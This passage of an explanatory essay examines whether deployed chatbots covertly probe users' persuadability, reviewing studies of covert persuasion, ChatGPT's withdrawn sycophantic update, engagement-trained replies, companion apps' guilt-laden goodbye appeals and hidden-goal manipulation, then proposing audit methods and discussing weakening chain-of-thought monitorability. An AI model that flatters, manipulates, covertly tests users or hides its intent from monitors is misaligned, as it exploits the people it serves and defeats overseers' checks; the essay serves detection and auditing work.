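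Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95 percent confidence interval about 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the covert arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

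After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even so, 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, had argued a few months earlier that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

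Rare exposure explains only part of the small effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings to bring up UBI encountered the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. The covert argument was also brief. The sentences that named UBI typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

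Some participants seem to have noticed the attempts to persuade them. On a five-point scale, the covert group agreed 0.13 points more than users of the ordinary version that the app was trying to persuade them, and 0.14 points less that they would keep using it. Participants had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than people using a chatbot outside a study.

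Velez and colleagues also took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generated new replies using a model told to persuade openly. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training that rewards a chatbot for both changing minds and pleasing users might therefore favor covert persuasion.

This chatbot didn't need to test participants, because the researchers had already asked them about UBI and told the chatbot which side to argue. They didn't train the chatbot on the results, so it couldn't learn from one participant how to persuade another. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would lead a chatbot to test its users.

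It does suggest that testing would have gained this chatbot very little. Participants averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI if the model argued for it, and 1.8 if it argued against. If the chatbot had asked a test question in the first conversation, it would have had one or two more in which to use the answer. In the renovation example, even a perfectly revealing question needed eight later turns to be worth asking. If knowing more about each person had made the argument 5 percent more effective, as profiles did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect would have grown by less than 0.002 standard deviations, about a tenth of the estimate's standard error.

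A chatbot with a broader aim would have more chances to use what it learned. Knowing that someone defers to experts could help it argue about heating, diets or investments as well as UBI. A chatbot that aims to keep people talking has a chance to use what it learned in every conversation.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies train chatbots on how users react. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

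OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred the responses of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. After the release, OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In its own, more cautious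 account, OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including some to memory.

Besides using ratings, OpenAI had ChatGPT show people two answers side by side and recorded which they preferred, millions of times a day. These choices were a large part of GPT-4o's training, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

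The episode is good evidence that training on users' reactions can change a deployed chatbot in ways its developer neither wanted nor noticed in time, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot tested its users. If flattery pleases most people, a model can learn to flatter without any information about the person it is talking to, much as the renovation chatbot could cite savings to everyone. OpenAI did see cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, which could be a form of tailoring, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

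Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices also apply to one answer at a time, so they do little to reward a question that helps only later. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Three months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it described work on measuring usefulness over the long term. Such measures may help prevent flattery, but if OpenAI used them as rewards, they would also reward the model for questions that prove useful weeks later, including questions about the user's character. OpenAI doesn't say in the later statement whether it trains on them.

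### Choosing replies that keep people chatting

Chai, an app on which people chat with virtual friends, mentors and fictional characters, has used engagement more directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on millions of replies from the app. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting after it. At each turn, a small language model usually wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

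In one experiment, separate groups of new users had chatbots with one of three reward models, or with none, for 30 days. The table shows how much each reward model increased average conversation length and the share of users still active on day 30, compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
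| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues report that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent overall. The replies that prolonged conversations most were evidently different from those that were best at bringing people back.

A reward model like this would probably give questions higher scores, because people tend to answer them. But a question about the user's favorite film would score as well as one about their trust in experts if both drew a reply. A later version counted a chatbot's reply as a success if the user sent at least two more messages, so learning about the user would have had to help almost immediately to affect the score. In that version, the reward model's input was also limited to about the last 200 words of the conversation.

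The chatbot's weights didn't change either, so it couldn't learn to ask a question now and use the answer later. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. If the reward in such a loop covered weeks of use instead of two messages, the setup would be much closer to one where testing users increases the chatbot's reward.

### Memory, advertising and usage targets

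OpenAI says it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

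These targets can influence which version of a model a company releases, as HH's return rates did, but they don't show that training rewards the model for return visits. Meta has described a closer link between engagement and training for its AI characters, which its developers trained with engagement as the declared goal.

ChatGPT has also carried advertising since February 2026, at first only for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By August, OpenAI had extended the ads to other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Users can turn off this personalization but will still see ads related to the current chat, according to an OpenAI help page. The company also predicts which users are under 18 so that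 it can avoid showing them ads. This age prediction is an example of a deployed product passively inferring a personal trait other than persuadability.

OpenAI reports that the ads are becoming more relevant as it learns from feedback. A system that learns from people's responses to ads could work like a contextual bandit, but it would experiment with ads rather than with ChatGPT's replies. The chatbot itself would gain from testing the homeowner's deference to experts only if clicks or sales counted in its training. Such training would contradict OpenAI's statements that it optimizes answers for helpfulness and that ads don't influence them.

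Memory could do more than advertising to make testing users worthwhile. Within a single chat, a chatbot has only a few turns to use what it learns from a question, but if it remembers the answer, it can use it for months. Newsday reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in December 2025 that ChatGPT's personalization needed more work. Better personalization would make information about the user more valuable, whether the model used it to help or to persuade.

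### Appeals when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they profit when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers counted the replies that used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or other emotional pressure.

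On PolyBuzz, 59 percent of the replies contained such an appeal, compared with 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average across the five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, made no such appeals. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though the company had published its work on engagement training two years earlier. Its models may have changed since, but the result doesn't support the idea that such training caused the appeals.

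De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. After a neutral goodbye from the chatbot, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After a reply that hinted at "one more thing", they sent 3.60. The other appeals, such as complaining that the user was leaving already, produced between 0.93 and 1.59. Curiosity and anger seemed to drive the effect, not enjoyment or guilt.

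It is unknown whether the apps' appeals varied with the user. The researchers started a new account or a new chat for every conversation, so the chatbot had little information about the user. The same language model also played every user, with the same instructions. The appeals appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers conclude that they are part of the apps' default behavior. This fits a tactic used on everyone better than one chosen for a particular person. On three of the apps, including Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so differences between replies could also reflect the characters' personalities.

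A chatbot that has a longer history with a user could also use its appeals to test what works on that person. De Freitas and colleagues read about 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after an appeal. About 43 percent of these people replied politely, 31 percent were curious and 15 percent objected, although their reactions depended heavily on which appeal they had received. A chatbot that remembered such reactions could try guilt on one person next time and curiosity on another. An audit that uses new accounts would miss this because those accounts have no history.

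### Experiments that people run

Researchers and companies also run covert experiments themselves, using chatbots. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes one that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI-powered accounts to post arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Anyone who finds a comment convincing can award it a "delta". The researchers planned to tell the forum about the experiment only after it ended, so users had no chance to consent.

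The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won a delta.

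Personalized replies won a delta 18.0 percent of the time, generic replies 16.8 percent, replies from the model trained on past winners 9.0 percent, and human comments 2.7 percent. Using the inferred profile added only 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, so these rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts that received a comment.

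This system combined passive inference with tailoring. The people running it decided what to vary and what to measure. It wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, but nothing in the published design favored replies for what the poster's response would reveal.

A company could also use its A/B tests to learn which kinds of users respond most to each version of a chatbot, as well as which version does better on average. It could then assign versions accordingly. The company would be learning who is persuadable, even if the chatbot never asked a question for that purpose.

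### What outsiders cannot see

None of these studies or company accounts reports a deployed chatbot actively testing how persuadable its users are. But none of the researchers looked for it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Outsiders rarely know what a chatbot's training rewards. OpenAI explained the role of thumbs-up ratings in the April 2025 update only after the update had failed, and its account leaves out the weight of each reward signal and whether any of them covers more than a single reply. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the model had any incentive to ask questions whose answers would help it later.

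Transcripts are incomplete evidence too, because they contain only the replies that users received. Chai's app usually discarded three of the four candidate replies at each turn. A researcher would need to see the discarded ones to find out whether such a system selects revealing questions over equally helpful replies. Long histories with real users are private, and research ethics rules prevented De Freitas and colleagues from sharing even the chats from their own experiments.

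Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes. Independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. That could work well for a chatbot that pushes one policy. But a chatbot that tested its users might ask the homeowner about experts and someone else about their neighbors, and either question could pass for ordinary politeness. The company that runs the chatbot could compare thousands of such questions with what the chatbot did after each answer, but outsiders don't have those records.

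## How to detect covert testing of users

One question about trusting experts can't show whether a chatbot is testing the homeowner or just making conversation. An auditor can learn more by comparing many conversations that differ in a single respect. An audit for covert testing would look for three signs:

1. The chatbot's utterances reveal more about a persuadability trait than the task requires.
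2. What it says next depends on how uncertain the trait still is.
3. Its later attempts at persuasion depend on how the user answered.

Any one of these signs could have an innocent cause. A talkative model might draw out a lot about people without using it. A polite model avoids asking about things the user has already made clear. A model that tailors its replies will react to an answer even if the question wasn't a test. All three signs together, for the same trait, would be hard to explain except as testing.

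This combination is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it. But researchers have used several of its parts for other purposes.

### Measuring what an utterance reveals

To check whether a chatbot learns more than it needs to, an auditor can use simulated users with planted traits:

1. Write pairs of simulated homeowners with the same house, budget and opening message, one of whom defers to experts while the other is skeptical.
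2. Let the chatbot talk to them, and pause after each thing it says.
3. Collect many replies to that utterance from both kinds of homeowner, and calculate how much a typical reply would reveal about which kind is answering.
4. Have a baseline assistant, instructed only to give good heating advice, continue the conversation from the same point, and make the same calculation.
5. Compare the two, using only utterances that independent judges rate as equally helpful.

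The quantity in step 3 is the expected information gain. If *b* is the probability that the homeowner is deferential, the remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

H(*b*) = −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the trait is certain. The expected gain is the uncertainty before the reply minus the average uncertainty after it. For example, a chatbot might start with even odds that a homeowner is deferential and ask, "Do you usually go with what experts say?" If 80 percent of deferential homeowners and 30 percent of the rest would say yes, the answer would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.81 on average, a gain of 0.19 bits. The first sign of covert testing would be that the chatbot's utterances consistently had a higher expected gain than the baseline's.

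Researchers already measure information gain in conversations, but nobody seems to have applied such measures to persuadability. *GuessingGame* (2025) scores a model's open-ended questions by how far each answer shifts an estimate of what a hidden object is. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) estimates how many bits another question on each topic would yield by multiplying the remaining uncertainty by how often questions on that topic have produced something new. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) scores how far each turn advances the user's own request, which could help with the comparison in step 5.

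The hardest part is deciding what information the task requires. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, solved this for 5,251 problems in fields such as logic and medicine by working out the smallest set of missing facts that would settle each answer. The models they tested tended to ask too little, often stopping before they had enough information. When a logic problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. A chatbot that asked about trust in experts but not about the boiler's age would therefore deserve a closer look. But advice about heat pumps has no answer key, so auditors would first have to agree on which questions a good adviser needs to ask.

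Judging questions by how natural they sound would not work as well. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers told chatbots to collect personal data from people. One version asked follow-up questions closely related to each person's original concern, which made the conversation more coherent and natural.

### Checking whether it stops asking once it knows

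To look for the second sign, an auditor could write three versions of the homeowner's opening message. All three mention a knee operation, to keep the topic the same. In one, the homeowner followed the surgeon's instructions despite doubts. In another, the homeowner ignored the instructions. The third leaves out whether the homeowner followed them.

If the story about following instructions raised the probability of deference to 95 percent, a chatbot would gain only 0.04 bits of information by asking about experts, compared with 0.19 bits after the third message. A chatbot that tests for deference should therefore ask about it less often after either revealing story, but ask about the boiler just as often.

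The homeowner should reveal the trait through a story rather than by saying "I always trust experts", because any polite speaker would avoid asking a question the other person has just answered. This test is also a proposal.

### Changing only the user's answer

The third sign requires evidence that the chatbot uses what it hears. The most direct test is to copy one conversation, change the user's answer, and compare what follows:

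1. Find a conversation in which the chatbot asked about trusting experts.
2. Copy everything up to the answer, then add "Mostly" to one copy and "Not usually" to the other.
3. Generate the rest of the conversation from each copy, with the same system prompt, memory and settings.
4. Have judges who see only the chatbot's later replies record whether it cites engineers.
5. Repeat with many other conversations.

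If the chatbot cites engineers in 40 percent of conversations after "Mostly" and 30 percent after "Not usually", the answer has changed how it persuades people. Ordinary transcripts can't show that the answer caused the difference, because people who give different answers also differ in other ways that affect the conversation.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses a similar method to study simulated mental-health conversations. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation, rewrote the user message just before it to be less heated, and had the chatbot reply again. They also had it reply again to the original message, because a chatbot's replies vary by chance and a new reply might have been better even without the rewriting.

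*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) comes closer to persuasion. It pairs a customer message that discloses a vulnerability with a matched message that states the opposite. The business running the assistant either gives it a hidden sales goal or doesn't. The measure of targeting, τ, is the goal's effect on exploitative replies to the vulnerable message minus its effect on such replies to the matched one:

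τ = (vulnerable, goal − vulnerable, no goal) − (matched, goal − matched, no goal)

Suppose the goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 5 to 25 percent for vulnerable customers and from 5 to 10 percent for the others. The increases are 20 and 5 percentage points, so τ is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any pushiness the goal causes toward everyone and any difference in how the assistant treats vulnerable people when it has no goal.

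In that design, customers disclose their situation without being asked, so the method can reveal tailoring but not whether the assistant sought the information. An audit for covert testing would have to apply the method to answers that the chatbot itself prompted users to give, and combine the result with the other two signs.

### Comparing a model before and after training

To find out whether engagement training taught a model to test its users, an auditor would look for the three signs in the same model before and after the training.

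The versions from before and after training should continue identical conversations from the same point. If each held its own conversations, the trained version might ask more questions because its conversations lasted longer. The calculation of τ is the same, except that training replaces the sales goal. τ then measures how much more the user's answer affects later persuasion after training than before. No one has published this comparison for persuadability.

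### Altering the model's internal estimate

During a conversation, an auditor with access to a model's activations can also steer its internal estimate of the homeowner's deference, using a probe that does better than counting words.

In one useful version, the auditor leaves "Mostly" in the transcript but pushes the chatbot's estimate of the homeowner's deference toward "skeptical". If the chatbot then cites engineers less often, the answer was probably affecting its replies through that estimate. If nothing changes, the chatbot may be reacting to the words alone, or the probe may have missed the part of the model that affects its replies. The auditor should also push the activations equally far in an unrelated direction, because any large disturbance can alter a model's replies.

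Chen and colleagues have steered a model's picture of attributes such as age, but using steering to study covert testing is still a proposal.

### How many conversations an audit needs

In the example above, changing the answer raised the share of conversations that cite engineers from 30 to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs this many conversations in each arm, meaning with each answer:

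*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.35 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection. The 356 conversations should all be different, since repeating one conversation 356 times would show only how the chatbot treats that homeowner. Comparing the effect of the answer before and after training takes four groups instead of two. If the answer made no difference before training and a difference of 10 percentage points afterward, the auditor would need about 680 conversations in each group.

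An audit needs far more conversations when the chatbot targets few users. If the chatbot treats only 2 percent of users this way and the auditor can't pick them out beforehand, getting 356 of them in each arm takes 356 / 0.02 = 17,800 conversations per arm. This assumes the auditor can identify the affected users afterward, perhaps from a questionnaire, and compare only them. Otherwise the auditor has to compare all users, and a rise of 10 points among 2 percent of them moves the overall rate only from 30.0 to 30.2 percent. Detecting that takes about 826,000 conversations per arm.

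With simulated users, the rarity of vulnerable people isn't a problem, because the auditor can make every user vulnerable. But the auditor has to guess which trait the chatbot exploits. Checking 20 traits creates 20 chances of a false alarm, and a standard correction for this nearly doubles the number of conversations needed per trait. The total would be about 27,000 conversations, which is a lot for human participants but manageable for simulated ones.

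### Existing tests for manipulation

Existing tools mostly look for manipulative language or measure its effects. In the largest such study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option, while others read cards that favored one option.

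The researchers gave the model a goal and either told it to use manipulative tactics (explicit steering) or told it not to deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies with explicit steering and 8.8 percent with non-explicit steering.

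More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence, and the two kinds of steering often had similar effects on what people believed and did. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change toward the model's position, while those that maligned other groups were associated with more. Counting tactics, like the detectors that Shen and colleagues tried, was a poor guide to whether the tactics worked.

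The 8.8 percent figure shows that a model with a goal can manipulate people without being told to. It doesn't show what a model would do without a hidden goal, because both versions had one. None of the eight tactics is asking questions, so a chatbot could ask every user whether they trust experts, use the answers to choose its arguments, and still score zero.

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tried to identify manipulative assistants from their conversations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played both the assistants and the users in conversations about eight kinds of decision, such as whether to make an investment or report misconduct at work. Some of the assistants had instructions to lead users to worse decisions. A detector that answered yes or no almost never flagged a harmless assistant, but it missed 73 percent of the malicious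 ones. When the detector scored each conversation from 0 to 10 and flagged scores above a low threshold, it missed 20 percent. Pi and colleagues report the threshold that worked best, so the detector might do less well on new conversations.

Malicious assistants that planned their strategy in advance got lower manipulation scores, and simulated users went along with them more often. So a detector may be least likely to catch the most persuasive assistants. The conversations also had at most one extra exchange, which gave the assistants little room to ask a question and use the answer.

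### A warning interface and its hidden helper

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested whether warnings protect people during a conversation. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM warned about half of them that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then labeled suspicious replies and let people open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive.

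People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78 percent reduction. This is strong evidence that people can resist a manipulative chatbot when they get accurate warnings about what it is doing.

However, this accuracy depended on information from inside the chatbot. The researchers had it choose a tactic and write down its plan before each reply, and DISARM displayed what the plan contained. They had first tried to build a classifier that could identify the tactics without the plans. Two of the researchers independently labeled the tactics in 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance. Smith and colleagues gave up on the classifier and call building a reliable one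 an open problem.

If trained people can't agree on whether a reply contains flattery or false authority, they will probably struggle even more to agree on whether a question is a test. The changed-answer test partly avoids this problem because its judges only have to recognize whether the chatbot cited engineers. Comparing the two copies then indicates whether the question was a test.

Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show how false warnings would affect people. A warning about an honest medical assistant could lead someone to reject good advice.

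### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a chatbot's reasoning included "find out whether they trust experts, then choose the argument", an auditor would have good evidence of a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave is promising but misses some misbehavior, and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful.

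That warning now looks justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Covert testing would be especially easy to miss in a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to ask certain questions out of habit, without a plan. It might write only that a question would help the user feel heard, just as the models trained by Williams and colleagues usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. A suspicious passage is therefore a good reason to run the changed-answer test on that conversation, but the test is still useful when the reasoning looks innocent.

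### False positives

Good assistants also ask questions, and the best ones choose questions based on what they are still uncertain about. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates what kind of diagram a user wants, then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In some of the medical problems used by Huang and colleagues, each finding determines what to ask next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually collected all the facts.

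Doctors and tutors also have good reasons to ask about character. A doctor who learns that a patient rarely finishes a course of tablets might prescribe an injection instead. An auditor should therefore record whether the user's answer changes the recommendation or only the argument for it. Whether a user defers to experts has no bearing on whether a heat pump suits their house, so a chatbot that uses this information only to choose an argument is harder to defend.

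An audit can show that a chatbot tests people and uses the results, but not whether the testing is harmful. That depends on whose aims the testing serves and whether the user knows about it. For example, a tutor may ask whether a student prefers stories or experiments, then change how the lesson is presented but not what it teaches. The student can see why the tutor is asking and benefits from the change.

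False alarms would also be a serious problem for any tool that flags individual conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a covert test, and a detector catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, then in a million conversations it would flag 800 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Only about 7 percent of its warnings would be right. Comparing two groups of conversations is more reliable, because innocent questions should be about equally common in both.

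### False negatives

An audit could also find nothing even though the chatbot exploits people's traits. The most likely reason is that users reveal so much unprompted that the chatbot doesn't need to ask. In *Power of Words* (2025), chatbots tried to get particular kinds of personal information from people. Whatever other information they were after, more than 76 percent of the conversations also revealed details of the person's lifestyle. A chatbot that only used such details would not show the first two signs. The audit would be correct that the chatbot wasn't testing users, but it wouldn't rule out manipulation.

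A chatbot may also guess how persuadable a user is without running a test. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) told 18 models to guess who had written neutral questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 offered guesses about the writer's gender, race, education and other attributes almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. The guesses leaned heavily toward stereotypes, such as an educated writer living in a city. A model that assumed every homeowner defers to experts would have no reason to test them, and might treat skeptical homeowners badly.

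Standard benchmarks can also miss a chatbot that targets only a few users, as they did for Williams and colleagues. Giving every simulated user the trait it targets would help, but only if the simulated users behave enough like real people. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios in which simulated users have planted vulnerabilities, acknowledges that these users may lack real people's changing emotions, irrationality and resistance. In the Gemini study, Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real participants. A model trained on real people might also ask questions that get useful answers from them but not from a simulated homeowner.

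Memory also makes covert testing harder to detect. A chatbot could ask a user in March whether they trust experts, then use the answer to choose an argument in June. Auditors who reviewed each conversation separately would find only an odd question in the first and a well-chosen argument in the second.

### What company records could establish

An outside auditor with access to a company's logs could answer several questions that transcripts leave open. The logs would have to contain the model version, system prompt and stored memories behind each reply, as well as any candidate replies the system discarded and their scores. The auditor would also need a description of the training reward. Memory records would let the auditor connect, for example, a question in a March conversation with an argument in a June one.

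The company could not establish cause and effect from logs alone. People who say they trust experts may hear more about engineers because they ask about them, and may buy more heat pumps because they had already decided to. To test whether hearing about engineers leads people to buy, the company would need randomized holdouts, which are small groups of randomly chosen users for whom it changes one thing.

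One holdout group could use the model as it was before engagement training. If the trained model asked more revealing questions at the same stage of similar conversations, the training would be the likely cause. For a second group, the company could hide users' answers to questions about their character from the model on later turns. If the model then persuaded these users less, their answers had been helping it. But hiding part of a conversation could also make the chatbot less persuasive by making it seem forgetful, so for a third group the company should hide an equally long answer about something else, such as the layout of their home.

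This applies the changed-answer test to real people without altering what they say. It needs many users, but large companies have them. Two groups of 826,000 would together be about 0.3 percent of a service's 500 million users. For comparison, Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed only about 260 people to test their warnings, because they expected a sizable average effect.

The auditor would have to control, or at least verify, the random assignment and decide beforehand which traits and outcomes to compare, so that the company couldn't choose whichever comparison looked best. The auditor could run the analysis on the company's own computers, so that private conversations never left them. Users would also need to know that such audits take place, since an undisclosed audit would itself be a covert experiment.
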